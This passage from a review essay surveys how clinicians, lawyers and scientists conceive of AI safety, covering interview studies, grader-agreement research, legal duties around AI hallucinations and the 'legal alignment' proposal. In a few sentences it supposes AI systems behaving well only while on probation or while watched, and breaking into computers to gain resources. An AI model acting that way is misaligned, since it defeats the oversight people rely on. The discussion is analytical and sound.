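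The patients mostly trusted the technology but wanted company. One said they would know the machines were doing a good job but would still feel a bit lost without a nurse. It is hard to say whether this is a view about safety, since loneliness is not harm in the usual sense, but a nurse who visits less often also notices less.

The interviewers asked how hospitals should investigate incidents, so accountability was bound to come up. What the nurse said about it is therefore more informative than its appearance among the themes. The study also provides little evidence about doctors, since the participant list includes four nurses and two pharmacists but only one identifiable doctor, a trainee anaesthetist.

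### After the regulator says yes

*Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems* (Macrae, 2024) covers more of the health system but includes few clinicians. Between August 2019 and August 2021, Macrae held 40 interviews with 35 people who worked on AI in English health care. Seventeen were regulators or standard-setters and seven were technology developers. Only six were clinicians, and all of them already worked on developing or deploying AI, so they can't represent ordinary doctors and nurses.

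Many of the harms these people feared would occur after a regulator had approved a tool. For example, some software removes apparently normal X-rays from the radiologist's list. One regulator pointed out that such software may recognise 100 abnormalities without being able to recognise a normal X-ray. A patient with an abnormality outside those 100 would then get the same result as a healthy patient, and a human might never look at the image. A hospital manager said the patient would probably come back six months later with something that had obviously been there all along.

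The clinicians suggested ways to protect patients from the mistakes an AI tool will make. One would use AI only for conditions that doctors have several chances to catch, because missing a condition could be fatal when there is little time to treat it. Another would keep auditing 10% of images for as long as the tool was in use.

One developer called the risks "quite minimal", reasoning that no one would deploy AI without supervision. Clinicians answered that radiology has a system for catching discrepancies but other areas of practice often don't. Habli and colleagues give another reason for doubt. Doctors must either recheck everything the AI does, which saves them little time, or trust it, and they may take the blame in either case.

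Macrae sorted the interview material with a framework from a study of the 2018 crash in which an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian. A researcher who starts with categories from a car crash may be too quick to see them in a hospital. But Macrae also added two categories in response to the interviews, one for biases built into data and another for exaggerated claims about what a product can do.

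### Jordan, six years later

All of this fieldwork predates ChatGPT. *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* (Abu Assab, Al Bahar and colleagues, 2026) is based on more recent interviews, held between November 2025 and February 2026. The 22 participants were 11 physicians, five nurses, three pharmacists and three allied health professionals, a group that includes nutritionists.

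Much of what they heard was similar to what staff at the English hospital had said in 2019. A nurse said that an AI might read a pain score, while nurses also look at the patient's face and breathing. A senior cardiologist would not trust a tool until it had proved that it "works safely in our patients and in our hospital". An infectious disease specialist explained that location matters because bacteria in Jordan and the United States resist different antibiotics, so a tool trained on American prescriptions could recommend the wrong drug. The specialist called this "a patient safety catastrophe waiting to happen", using "catastrophe" in a very different sense from alignment researchers.

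Participants also cared about what the tool was for. One was comfortable with AI that flags an abnormal heart trace, because that creates a conversation, but not with AI that chooses a drug, because that closes the conversation.

The most common fear, which 17 of the 22 raised, was of errors that sound confident. A consultant surgeon said that a junior doctor's mistakes usually show, perhaps in a missed examination or an uncertain voice, but that an AI may give a wrong answer confidently and a junior doctor may not feel able to question it. One of Macrae's interviewees had already warned that neural networks can be "highly confident *and* wrong". That warning was about using a model's confidence score to decide when to call a human, while the surgeon was worried about how a confident answer affects the person reading it.

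The study can't show that chatbots caused the shift. Some participants had used AI or something like it, but others were guessing about the future, and one general practitioner said they had never seen AI in a clinic. Jordan also differs from England in relevant ways. Participants knew of no Jordanian law on clinical AI, and one nurse worked in a hospital where some wards still kept paper records. Any difference between the studies could therefore come from the country rather than the date. The similarities are better evidence because they appear despite the differences in country and date.

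A period of probation like the cardiologist's reassures clinicians more than it does alignment researchers. Clinicians trust a tool more as its record gets longer, much as they would a new colleague. This is surely the right approach for an insulin pump, but a clean record is less reassuring for a system that understands it is on probation, because it might behave well only until the probation ends.

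*Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (Huotari, Mikkonen and colleagues, 2026) is a systematic review of 26 qualitative studies, based on a search of five databases in December 2024. One of the 26 is the insulin pump study, so the review is not independent evidence for it, and four are from Bangladesh with the same lead author. The reviewers also decided partway through to leave out physicians, which removed 77 studies. Their five overall findings cover benefits, professional roles, communication, practical obstacles, and ethics and regulation, and none has patient safety as its heading. That probably reflects the question, which was about AI in general, but it suggests that safety is only one of the things clinicians think about when asked about AI.

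### Physicians, nurses and pharmacists

The review is more useful for comparing professions. The interviews suggest that physicians, nurses and pharmacists all worry about harm to patients but look for it in different places.

| Profession | What they fear | What would reassure them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physicians | A wrong diagnosis, and blame whether they follow the tool or overrule it | Keeping the final decision, with clear rules on liability |
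| Nurses | A tool that misses what they see at the bedside, with no easy way to challenge it | Hospital approval, manual overrides and a clear route for raising concerns |
| Pharmacists | Wrong doses and dangerous combinations of drugs | An independent check of the patient's full medication history |

The Jordanian cardiologist said that if a doctor overrules the AI and the patient does badly, people will ask why the doctor ignored it. He or she also said that doctors, as the professionals, are still responsible if they follow the AI and it is wrong.

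An intensive care nurse in Jordan explained that nurses have no accepted way to object when they think a doctor's order based on an AI recommendation is wrong. "Nurses carry risk but not authority", the nurse said. An oncology nurse would trust a tool the hospital had verified, because a nurse can't evaluate an algorithm alone. The hierarchy in Jordanian hospitals may partly explain this deference. The intensive care staff in England wanted to keep control themselves, and 17 American nurses in a study reviewed by Huotari and colleagues also stressed autonomy in making decisions.

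Pharmacists worried about information the tool doesn't have. One in Jordan noted that patients often don't mention the herbal remedies they take because they don't consider them medicine. If the remedies aren't entered into the AI, it will find no interaction, and that result may reassure everyone. Only three pharmacists took part in that study, and several of the researchers had a background in clinical pharmacy and asked follow-up questions about drugs. The review offers some support from a study of 35 pharmacists in the United Arab Emirates, who thought ChatGPT could reduce medication errors but risked giving wrong recommendations based on obsolete drug databases.

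Each profession seems to worry most about the mistakes it is responsible for catching. If so, a hospital that asks only its physicians whether a tool is safe will tend to hear about diagnosis and liability, and may learn too late about problems involving herbal remedies.

### When protecting the doctor harms the patient

Mansi and Riedl (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems*, looked more closely at liability. (XAI is explainable AI, which gives people reasons for its output.) They showed 10 physicians, from second-year residents to experienced clinicians, an imaginary records system that recommends drugs and doses. They asked what mistakes the system, and physicians using it, might make, but deliberately left the law out of their questions.

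All 10 worried that physicians would accept the AI's recommendation without thinking. One imagined the system diagnosing a patient's chest pain as acid reflux, and the doctor treating the reflux and missing a heart attack. Mansi and Riedl count this as a legal concern because such reliance could amount to negligence, but it is just as much a fear of hurting someone. The legal concern is clearer in the three physicians who said they did not know how AI would affect the ways they protect themselves from lawsuits. One of them wondered how a record of having rejected the AI's advice would look in court. Another said of a prescription, "it's still 100% on me".

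Most of the physicians would ignore the AI if it disagreed with them, because following it might expose them to more liability. Mansi and Riedl point out that this could cancel the tool's benefits, since it helps most when the doctor has missed something. Suppose the doctor and the tool disagree about 10 of every 100 patients, and the tool is right about six of those 10. A doctor who always overrules it makes six mistakes that a second look might have prevented. Many participants in Jordan also said they would fall back on conventional practice to protect themselves until the law was clear.

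Two parts of what clinicians mean by safety can therefore conflict. Making someone answerable is supposed to prevent avoidable harm, but a doctor who expects to take all the blame may practise in a way that causes it. Doctors often misjudge how courts divide that blame. Mansi and Riedl cite research showing that physicians change how they practise because of legal risks they do not accurately understand.

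The 10 physicians also overlooked a danger that legal scholars have described. An AI that keeps learning from new patients can get better on average while getting worse at one rare form of a disease. A hospital that monitored only overall accuracy would miss the decline.

### Whether clinicians agree on a safe answer

If clinicians share a concept of safety, they should mostly agree when they apply it to the same case. Chatbots make this easy to test, because several doctors can grade the same answer.

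The largest set of grades comes from HealthBench, OpenAI's test of how well models handle health conversations. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether an answer met a given criterion. In most cases two physicians graded the same answer, and the graders split in 22.5% of cases. This is better than chance, but not hugely. The physicians judged the criterion met 77% of the time, and two people grading at random at that rate would split in about 35% of cases. HealthBench's developers, who measured agreement differently, put it between 55% and 75%.

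A chatbot can meet a criterion without being safe, since some criteria concern things like whether it asked for more information. The criteria about sending people to emergency care are probably the closest to safety, and physicians disagreed with each other on these in 25.8% of cases.

Consistent differences between physicians account for only 2.4% of the variation in grades, so a few harsh graders do not explain the disagreement. Missing context or ambiguous wording in the conversation more than doubled the odds that physicians disagreed, whereas genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. This fits the clinical emphasis on particular patients. "Take ibuprofen" is good advice for most people with a headache but dangerous for someone with kidney disease, so a physician who doesn't know whether the person asking has kidney disease has to guess whether the advice is safe. But missing information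 explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and most of the rest remains unexplained.

Psychiatrists agreed even less. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies to invented mental health messages on eight factors. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 if raters agree perfectly and close to 0 if their ratings provide almost no reliable information about the reply. Researchers usually want at least 0.40. The psychiatrists scored between 0.09 and 0.30, and they disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where a bad reply could do the most damage.

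The three psychiatrists disagreed systematically, not just through carelessness. Some consistently scored higher than others, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale, and in interviews each gave a coherent account of good practice. One put safety first, another put keeping the person engaged first, and the third stressed the person's culture. A reply that tells a suicidal user to call an emergency line at once might satisfy the first psychiatrist, while the second might worry that it would end the conversation. With only three raters, the study can show that such differences exist but not how common they are.

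*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), on the same subject, is a striking exception. Clinicians judged how chatbots responded to suicide risk, and their agreement was about 0.77, again on a scale where 1 is perfect. They used structured criteria and labels such as "Best Practice", "Suboptimal but Low Potential for Harm" and "High Potential for Harm". Replies that shared information about suicide methods were among those given the worst label. The two studies used different replies and different statistics, so the size of the gap means little. Jafari's psychiatrists also had written criteria, so criteria alone don't guarantee agreement. My best guess is that specific criteria help because they define in advance what counts as harm. If so, some of the agreement reflects the judgment of whoever wrote the criteria.

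Researchers can also give clinicians a narrower definition of safety than the one clinicians use at work. In *Performance of a domain-specific large language model in answering patient questions* (2026), psychiatrists rated a response as safe if it "does not provide harmful recommendations". A kind reply to someone in crisis that never mentions getting help could be rated safe, because it recommends nothing harmful. The psychiatrists rated completeness separately, which might catch the omission. But in a hospital an omission alone can endanger a patient, as with the missing allergies that Fox and colleagues found in AI scribes' notes.

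All of these studies graded text without following any patients. A clinician concerned about harm in real use should therefore treat even unanimously favorable grades as a reason to start a pilot rather than as proof of safety.

### Doctors who warn of catastrophe

Human extinction hardly features in this research. The American Medical Association's survey did not offer it as an option, and the interviewers asked about particular tools or clinical work. Sujan and colleagues mention *The Terminator* only as a reason people might distrust AI. The largest failure that Macrae's interviewees discussed was the collapse of a whole line of care, for example because the supplier of a critical AI system went out of business.

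Some doctors have nonetheless warned of much worse. In *Threats by artificial intelligence to human health and human existence* (*BMJ Global Health*, 2023), Federspiel, Mitchell and colleagues described three threats from the misuse of AI: the surveillance and manipulation of populations, autonomous weapons, and mass unemployment with its effects on health. They also thought that artificial general intelligence that can improve itself might harm or subjugate people, and they called for a moratorium on developing it until effective regulation was in place.

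Two of the five, Ruth Mitchell and Carlos Umaña, have held senior positions in International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War. That organisation has long argued that doctors have a duty to help prevent nuclear war because medicine could do little for its victims. The same reasoning applies to any disaster that would overwhelm hospitals and is likely enough to worry about. Doctors have no special expertise in judging how likely such a disaster is, and for self-improving AI the paper relied on arguments from AI researchers. Doctors have more relevant expertise on unemployment and weapons, whose effects on health they have studied for decades.

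The warning is about AI as a threat to public health, like tobacco or nuclear weapons. It does not cover whether a particular tool is safe for a particular ward, so a doctor could consistently support the moratorium and approve an AI scribe.

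## Lawyers: duties kept and someone answerable

For lawyers, using AI safely means still meeting their duties to clients and courts, and having someone answer for errors. These duties, which are much older than AI, require a lawyer to know enough to do the work (competence), keep the client's affairs secret (confidentiality), check what others do on the lawyer's behalf (supervision) and never mislead a judge (candour). All four describe a person's conduct, so the same chatbot can be safe or unsafe depending on how a lawyer uses it.

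Clinicians also want someone to be answerable, but they care above all about injury to patients. A lawyer can breach a duty without hurting anyone. For example, a solicitor who pastes a client's letter into a public chatbot has probably broken confidentiality even if nobody else reads it.

### What the duties demand of a tool

In the United States, the main guidance is Formal Opinion 512, which the American Bar Association issued on 29 July 2024. UNC Law Library's *ABA Formal Opinion 512* lists its major themes as competence, confidentiality, communication with clients, candour and supervision. In England and Wales, the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) published a warning notice on 17 August 2026, and solicitors who disregard it risk disciplinary action. Like the American opinion, the SRA's *Misuse of AI* (2026) applies existing duties to AI instead of approving or banning particular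 products.

Lawyers have had the most public trouble with their duty of candour, because language models sometimes invent court cases. The SRA expects solicitors to make sure that every case they cite is genuine, relevant and possible to look up. In *Ayinde*, a 2025 English High Court case, a solicitor and a barrister faced an application to make them pay wasted costs over false citations, and the court referred both to their regulators. Blaming the AI is no defence, and good intentions offer only limited protection. In a 2026 family case, the court found that an unregistered barrister had misled it with AI hallucinations, though not deliberately.

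Using a tool that is usually right does not satisfy this duty. If a tool invents one citation in every 200, a brief with 30 citations has about a 14% chance of containing a fake. A lawyer who filed 50 such briefs a year without checking them would mislead a court about seven times. A lawyer who looked up every case might never do so, even with a much worse tool. Whether the lawyer can check the output therefore matters more than the tool's error rate, and a working link to each source may do more for safety than a slightly better model.

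A lawyer's duty of competence includes understanding the tool as well as the law. Under Opinion 512, lawyers don't have to become experts in AI, but they need a reasonable grasp of what a tool can and can't do. How thoroughly they must check its output depends on the tool and the task.

Confidentiality is about where the client's information goes. Opinion 512 requires the client's informed consent before a lawyer enters information about the case into a tool that learns from its inputs, and a standard clause in the engagement letter isn't enough. The SRA tells solicitors to make sure that client data stays in a secure environment, out of reach of unauthorised third parties, and that the provider doesn't keep it longer than necessary or train models on it without explicit authority. Paid tools don't necessarily provide these protections.

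A UK immigration tribunal went further in 2026, saying that entering client letters into "an open source AI tool, such as ChatGPT" places them "on the internet in the public domain". This misdescribes the technology, since ChatGPT is not open source and a prompt does not become a public web page. But the tribunal's comments also bear on legal professional privilege, which protects communications between lawyer and client from disclosure. The SRA warns that a client may lose this privilege permanently. A lawyer asks whether the information has left the lawyer's control at all, while an engineer would ask how likely a leak is.

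Supervision is the duty closest to what alignment researchers work on. Solicitors remain accountable for work others do for them, and a supervisor may be in breach if a junior colleague files false citations without adequate review. Looking up a citation takes a minute, but noticing that a draft left out the client's best argument may mean doing the research again. One in-house leader told LexisNexis, a legal publisher, that reviewing AI output can take as long as writing the draft. Alignment researchers call the general problem scalable oversight, and lawyers have not solved it either. A blog post on Legal Futures' *Growing number of lawyers worried about AI errors* page says that neither the SRA nor the barristers' regulator offers a practical way to assess whether a lawyer oversees AI-assisted work effectively.

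The profession also describes the failure as the person's. The SRA uses "misuse" even for a solicitor who means no harm but trusts a chatbot that invents a case. An alignment researcher would call the invention a failure of the model. The SRA holds the solicitor accountable for the result because "AI has no separate legal personality".

It is hard to say how often lawyers fall short. The Law Gazette reports that the SRA received 42 reports of AI-related wrongdoing between July 2025 and July 2026. These are allegations, not findings, and they include only mistakes that someone noticed and reported. In October 2026, a database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin listed 2,199 cases involving AI hallucinations, but it covers both lawyers and people who represent themselves.

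### What lawyers worry about

Invented content is also the most common worry in LexisNexis' *Scaling up* (2026), a survey of 543 UK legal professionals in mid-2026. Of the respondents, 83% were concerned about inaccurate or fabricated information, up from 57% at the start of 2024. They also worried about leaks of confidential data (53%) and becoming too reliant on AI (52%). Legal Futures reports some of the less common concerns, with 27% fearing that the quality of their own work would decline and 21% worrying about accidental bias.

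Two of the top three concerns closely match professional duties. A lawyer who passes on invented law breaches the duties of candour and competence, and a leak breaches confidentiality. Over-reliance threatens supervision. None of the reported concerns is about who is accountable for a mistake, but several of the senior lawyers and managers whom LexisNexis quotes raised it. Gerrit Beckhaus, a partner at the law firm Freshfields, said that "a qualified lawyer must remain accountable for the work product".

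The rise from 57% to 83% came while the share of lawyers using AI for legal work grew from 11% in 2023 to 94%. Lawyers who use a tool every week have more chances to see it go wrong, and courts were publicly criticising colleagues over the same period. LexisNexis suggests that doubts about the quality of the material behind the tools also explain the rise, and reports that 81% of lawyers feel more comfortable with AI "grounded in legal sources".

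LexisNexis sells legal AI of that kind, which gives it a reason to ask about grounding and put it at the centre of the report, though this doesn't make the percentages false. Grounding also hasn't always prevented errors. *The Consistency-Acceptability Divergence of LLMs in Judicial Decision-Making* (Zhang and Xu, 2025) cites an evaluation of three specialist legal research tools that found hallucination rates above 17%, and above 34% for one of them. Those tools are old for AI products, and current ones may do much better. Even so, a lawyer who feels comfortable with a grounded tool might check its output less.

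Surveys from bodies that don't sell AI are harder to find, but the closest one suggests that LexisNexis' respondents may be unusually keen users. The New Law Journal's *Small firms call for tech clarity as AI looms* (2025) reports SRA research in which only 12% of small law firms had tried generative AI. In the LexisNexis survey the following year, 68% of respondents from small firms used AI at least once a week. Adoption grew quickly, and a firm may not know what its staff use, which could explain some of the gap. But people who answer a legal technology company's questions about AI are probably also more interested in it than their colleagues. American figures vary just as much. Zhang and Xu cite one source in which 79% of US lawyers used AI, and also report that 80% of Florida lawyers did not.

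There is even less evidence about how lawyers see the dangers that concern alignment researchers. The National Law Review's *85 Predictions for AI and the Law in 2026* (2026) surveyed 84 legal professionals, but the only question about artificial general intelligence (AGI) was whether it would arrive in 2026. Of the 84, 77.4% said no, 9.5% said yes, and the rest were unsure or gave no answer. A respondent who said no might expect AGI in 2027 and fear it greatly, or might think the idea absurd.

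The respondents came from the editor's professional network, and the editor warns that they don't represent the profession and know far more about AI than the typical practising lawyer. The editor also asked whether lawyers who submit fabricated, AI-generated citations or filings should be disbarred, which is closer to how lawyers usually think about safety. Of the 61 people who answered, 15 said yes. The editor evidently thought it natural to ask about consequences for the lawyer, and did not ask what should happen to the company that built the tool.

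### Why lawyers prefer information to advice

All of this assumes that a lawyer stands between the AI and the client. Many people now ask a chatbot directly, and lawyers object to that for a different reason. Zhang and Xu cite surveys in which 83% of professionals thought it inappropriate for AI to give legal advice and 96% thought that AI representing clients in court "goes too far", though the percentages don't explain why.

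Cheong, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *(A)I Am Not a Lawyer, But…*, looked for the reasons by giving lawyers cases to judge. This makes their study better evidence of the concept lawyers use in practice than a list of worries would be. In August 2023, they held seven online workshops with 20 legal experts: 12 practising attorneys, four law professors, three students and a researcher. They had collected 33 realistic questions from an online legal advice forum and from legal practice, on matters such as housing, family disputes and employment. In each workshop, participants saw 20 of the questions, picked two to four, and chose the best response from seven strategies or wrote their own. The strategies ranged from a content warning or a refusal to recommending what the user should do. Participants then discussed their choices for about half an hour.

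Most votes went to the middle of the range, where the chatbot supplies relevant law or helps the user think through the question. Nobody chose a content warning, and few wanted the chatbot to recommend actions. American law already draws a similar line, since in general only licensed lawyers may apply the law to a particular person's situation. Cheong and colleagues illustrate the distinction with guidance for court staff in Texas, partly reproduced here in shortened form.

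| Staff may answer | Staff may not answer |
| --- | --- |
| How do I file a small claims action? | Would a small claims action or a civil action be better? |
| What does "certificate of service" mean? | My neighbours leave their children alone all day. Isn't that neglect? |
| What can I do if I can't afford the filing fee? | Am I responsible for debts that my ex-husband agreed to pay? |

Cheong and colleagues used the discussions to identify 25 dimensions that affect which response is appropriate, though the counts they give for their four categories add up to 24. The dimensions concern the user, the question, the AI's abilities and the effects on other people. For example, the appropriate response may depend on where the user lives, whether the user is a child, how much is at stake, and whether the user is trying to evade the police.

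One participant pointed out that people can act on a chatbot's bad legal advice more easily than on its bad medical advice. A patient usually still needs a professional to carry out the treatment, but someone who gets bad legal advice can fire an employee or file a complaint the same day.

Some of the reasons for preferring information would weaken as models improve. The experts worried about invented cases, laws that had changed since the model's training, and missing facts. "So many facts are missing," one said of a case. Lawyers spend much of a first meeting finding out what the client has not thought to mention, and several participants wanted chatbots to ask follow-up questions for the same purpose. Others objected that a chatbot that narrows down the facts and applies rules to them is already doing a lawyer's work.

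Other reasons would apply even to a chatbot that never made a mistake. What a client tells a lawyer is usually privileged, but a court can order an AI company to hand over a conversation in which a user admits a crime. A client can also sue a negligent lawyer, while participants said AI companies escape responsibility through immunity laws or terms that make users bear the loss. Better models would not fix either problem, though legislators could. These reasons are probably the clearest evidence that lawyers mean more by safety than a low rate of harm.

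The study is small and mostly American, and it was done when GPT-4 was new, with a grant from OpenAI. The experts reached only limited agreement, and some resisted any use of AI for legal questions. Those who used AI more were more open to it giving detailed, personal answers. If that holds generally, lawyers may have become more open to such answers since 2023 just by using the tools.

The workshops also didn't include clients, who may want something else. *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024) found that lay people were more willing to act on a language model's legal advice than on a lawyer's when they didn't know the source. They may have been right about some of the advice, but they had no easy way to tell whether they were.

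### Chatbots now give advice anyway

Chatbots in 2026 often cross the line that Cheong's experts preferred. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (Escher, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models from 2023 to 2026 on three-step conversations, each based on one of 65 American court cases about people who had given legal help without a licence. In each conversation, a user describes the victim's situation and asks for the kind of help that the court had ruled only a lawyer may give. The chatbots gave legal advice in 58.4% of 26,910 responses. The rate ranged from 20.3% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to 88.5% for DeepSeek R1, and newer models gave advice more often.

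The questions were designed to draw out advice, so the 58.4% figure can't be applied to ordinary legal conversations. Another AI model did the sorting, and it agreed with the two human labellers less (about 0.6, where 1 is perfect) than they agreed with each other (0.78). Escher and colleagues also say newer models recommend seeing a lawyer less often, but the trend was not statistically significant.

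Company policy may explain part of the change. In 2023, the document Anthropic used to shape its Claude models included instructions to prefer answers that did not seem to give specific legal advice and to "suggest asking a lawyer". The 2026 version compares Claude to a brilliant friend with a lawyer's knowledge. Claude Fable 5, released after the revision, gave legal advice 35.6 percentage points more often than the older Claude Haiku 4.5. But Fable 5 was Anthropic's top paid model and Haiku 4.5 its free one, so differences in ability may partly explain the gap.

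Because a chatbot can give advice without doing harm, the team asked four attorneys to review ten conversations each. The attorneys found invented documents and legal errors, but many of their criticisms were about how the chatbots dealt with the user. In a car accident case, chatbots never asked about neurological injuries, although in the attorney's experience clients tend to mention only broken bones. When homeowners asked how to stop a foreclosure sale, chatbots suggested options such as bankruptcy before establishing whether they could afford to keep the house. One chatbot asked an immigrant about overstayed visas and past arrests without any promise of confidentiality. Another drafted a threat to complain to the state insurance regulator, which the attorney thought might count as extortion.

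A pending lawsuit, *Nippon Life Insurance Co. v. OpenAI*, may determine whether a chatbot can practise law. The insurer alleges that ChatGPT advised a claimant and drafted dozens of court filings. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that ChatGPT "is not a 'person,' but a tool". The SRA starts from nearly the same premise, and this works in the client's favour because a solicitor who uses a tool is answerable for what it produces. If the user has no lawyer, treating the chatbot as a tool may leave only the user answerable.

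The rule against unlicensed practice also serves lawyers' interests by limiting competition. Escher and colleagues acknowledge that complaints come more often from lawyers than from consumers, and that most enforcement officials report few serious injuries in a given year. The attorneys compared the chatbots with competent counsel, but many users can't afford a lawyer. The study didn't measure whether those users would do better with a flawed chatbot or with no help, which seems the most important comparison for deciding whether the advice is unsafe.

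### Building law into AI systems

A smaller group of lawyers works on alignment itself. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), written by legal scholars and computer scientists, describes a field that tries to design AI systems that operate according to legal rules, principles and methods. Gillian Hadfield, who told McLean of a fear that AI systems could not follow legal rules, is a co-author. The paper distinguishes this work from regulating AI companies. If a company's AI sales agent commits fraud, a regulator would fine the company, while legal alignment tries to build an agent that won't commit fraud.

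They describe three ways to use the law. The most direct is to have the AI follow the rules that would bind a human in its place, whether or not those rules legally apply to software. An agent that builds a website would check the licence of each photograph because a human designer would have to.

Lawyers also have methods for interpreting vague instructions. Suppose a company tells its AI to "respect privacy", and a user asks the AI to work out from public information who runs an anonymous account. It is unclear whether the instruction covers public information. A judge interpreting a vague statute would look at the statute's purpose and at how earlier courts decided similar cases, and an AI could interpret its instructions the same way.

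Finally, the law has long governed people who act for others, which gives developers a model for AI agents. An employee who buys supplies for a firm has limited authority, must sometimes ask for clarification and can't always pass the job to someone else. Kolt and colleagues suggest similar limits for an AI that manages a user's money, along with a duty to avoid conflicts of interest.

Their best argument is about legitimacy. Someone has to decide how an AI should behave when people disagree, and for now AI companies mostly decide this themselves, in documents they write. In a democracy, citizens can vote out the people who make the laws, challenge the laws in court and demand reasons for decisions. They usually have an accepted procedure for finding out whether an act is legal, even if they never agree on whether it is moral. A company that builds its AI to follow the law can therefore point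 to an authority other than its own preferences.

This is a strong argument against letting companies choose values freely, but it leaves them more discretion than it might seem to. Kolt and colleagues list the choices that remain: which country's law applies, which areas of law count, how to interpret the law and how certain compliance must be. If an American company's agent runs on Irish servers and works for a user in Brazil, those choices could decide the outcome. They say it is still an open question who should have the authority to decide which country's law applies.

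Many of the dangers that worry alignment researchers involve crimes, so legal alignment could also reduce those dangers. An AI that broke into other computers to get more resources would usually be committing an offence. A system that reliably obeyed the law would not do this, even if its developers had given it the wrong goal.

Choosing the law as the target doesn't ensure that training will produce a system that reliably obeys it. A system might learn to obey only while people are watching. Kolt and colleagues warn that developers who train for high scores on tests of legal compliance could end up with systems that break the law in ways the tests miss, or exploit loopholes while keeping to its letter. They hope that AI might come to accept the law as a standard for its own conduct instead of merely avoiding penalties, but getting it to do so is itself the alignment problem.

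### Where the law is silent or unjust

Even perfect obedience to the law would not make an AI safe, because the law leaves out much of what people care about. A chatbot that flatters a lonely person into talking all night usually breaks no law. Legislators also wrote most laws for humans, who act slowly and one at a time. Kolt and colleagues give the example of many AI agents learning to get around rules against manipulating financial markets. They therefore call legal alignment a lower bound, necessary for safe AI but not sufficient.

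"Necessary" may be too strong. Society often relies on people breaking minor rules, as when a driver speeds to a hospital in an emergency, and a patient could die in a car that never exceeded the limit. Kolt and colleagues mention this case and accept that strict compliance may sometimes be unjust or harmful.

Unjust laws are a bigger problem. Governments have legalised slavery and racial discrimination, and Kolt and colleagues say that a robustly aligned AI would clearly not comply with such laws. Most readers will agree, but the exception weakens the argument from legitimacy, because someone has to decide which laws an AI should refuse to follow, by a standard that does not come from those laws. Kolt and colleagues concede that an AI free to choose could undermine the rule of law, and they suggest international human rights law as one possible standard. That would help with slavery, but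 much less with their harder example of a tax law that mainly hurts a minority too weak to change it.

Unlicensed legal practice is a milder example that chatbots already face. Under the most direct version of legal alignment, a chatbot would follow the rules for humans, so it should refuse most of what Escher's team asked for. This would protect some users from bad advice but leave others with no advice, partly because of a rule that also shields lawyers from competition. A supporter of legal alignment could answer that the rule should be changed openly. In 1999, after a federal court found that a program for drafting wills and similar documents amounted to practising law, the Texas legislature exempted software that carries a disclaimer. That change took a court case and a new statute for a single state, whereas an AI company can rewrite its model's instructions in an afternoon.

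Kolt and colleagues say that legal alignment is no substitute for making those responsible for an AI system's harms pay for them. They say a developer or user may still be liable even if the system was designed to comply with the law.

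## Scientists: reliable results, sound training and no dangerous misuse

Scientists can mean two different things by safe AI. One is that scientific results remain accurate, reproducible and honestly reported when AI is used, and that people keep the skills to produce them. The other, which comes from laboratory safety and biosecurity, is that AI does not help anyone cause harm with dangerous knowledge or materials.

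If a virologist asks a chatbot how to grow a particular virus and it invents a step, the experiment may fail or give a result that nobody can repeat. A correct and complete answer would help the virologist, but it could also help someone who wants to start an epidemic. Making a model more accurate therefore makes it more reliable for scientists but can also make it more dangerous if misused.

Many scientists would probably call the first problem "research integrity" and use "safety" only for the second. The evidence for the first meaning is also indirect, because the main surveys asked about attitudes, benefits and obstacles, not about what safe AI is.

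### A record that others can build on

A false result in a scientific paper can mislead everyone who builds on it. Insufficient accuracy or reliability was the biggest barrier to using generative AI in a survey of 2,459 academics, nearly all of them in the United States, that the research organisation Ithaka S+R ran in February and March 2024. Of these academics, 74% called it a moderate or large barrier. Physical scientists were more likely to see it as a major barrier (59%) than business researchers were (38%). The survey went to about 90,000 people, so fewer than 3% gave usable answers. Many of those who replied had barely tried the tools they were judging, and only 7% of the biomedical researchers among them used generative AI regularly in their work.

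Ithaka S+R also distinguishes ethics from research ethics, although the two overlap. A geneticist may object to a model trained mostly on data from Europeans because it is unfair to other populations, or because its wrong results about those populations would enter the scientific record.

The scientific record can mislead even if every paper in it reports its results accurately. If 20 teams test a useless drug, each with a 5% chance of seeing an effect by luck, on average one will see an effect. If only that team publishes, readers will think the drug works. Science therefore needs teams to publish null results, which are findings of no effect.

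Language models may make null results rarer. Evans (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, invited the scientists who wrote 121,640 recent preprints to judge ideas that models had derived from their papers, and 6,749 took part. No model spontaneously proposed a null hypothesis, which humans do more freely. Evans also analysed 39 million papers from 2010 to 2025 and found that claims of no effect fell sharply after ChatGPT's release, while the range of ideas narrowed. The timing suggests that language models may have contributed, but much else changed in science over those years. Scientists may also be partly responsible, since the participants preferred ideas that resembled their own and cared more about whether an idea was probably true than whether it was new.

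Training matters because somebody has to notice when the AI is wrong. *Virologist Opinions* (Walsh and Gronvall, 2025) reports on interviews with 20 people, 19 of them academic virologists, from May to July 2024. A few feared that scientists who rely on AI will understand the underlying science less well, and that the next generation will be worse at working out why an experiment failed. Physicians told the American Medical Association they had similar concerns about students and residents.

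Scientists want more checking of what AI produces, and checking may already take up much of the time that AI saves. For *AI in Science*, a Google project, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed over 600 scientists, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. The scientists also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and substantial demand for ways to verify AI output. If a laboratory can test 10 ideas a month and AI raises its supply of ideas from 12 to 100, it gains little unless it can tell which 10 are worth testing. A second AI may not help much with that yet, since Evans found that automated evaluators agreed only weakly with expert judgment.

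Readers of a paper can't check AI's contribution if they don't know about it. Springer Nature, a large scientific publisher, surveyed over 1,000 researchers in 2025, and *Researchers embrace AI. The disclosure gap is the challenge* (Trivedi, Matricardi and Kaindl, 2026) treats disclosure as a bigger problem than AI use.

### Why the polls disagree

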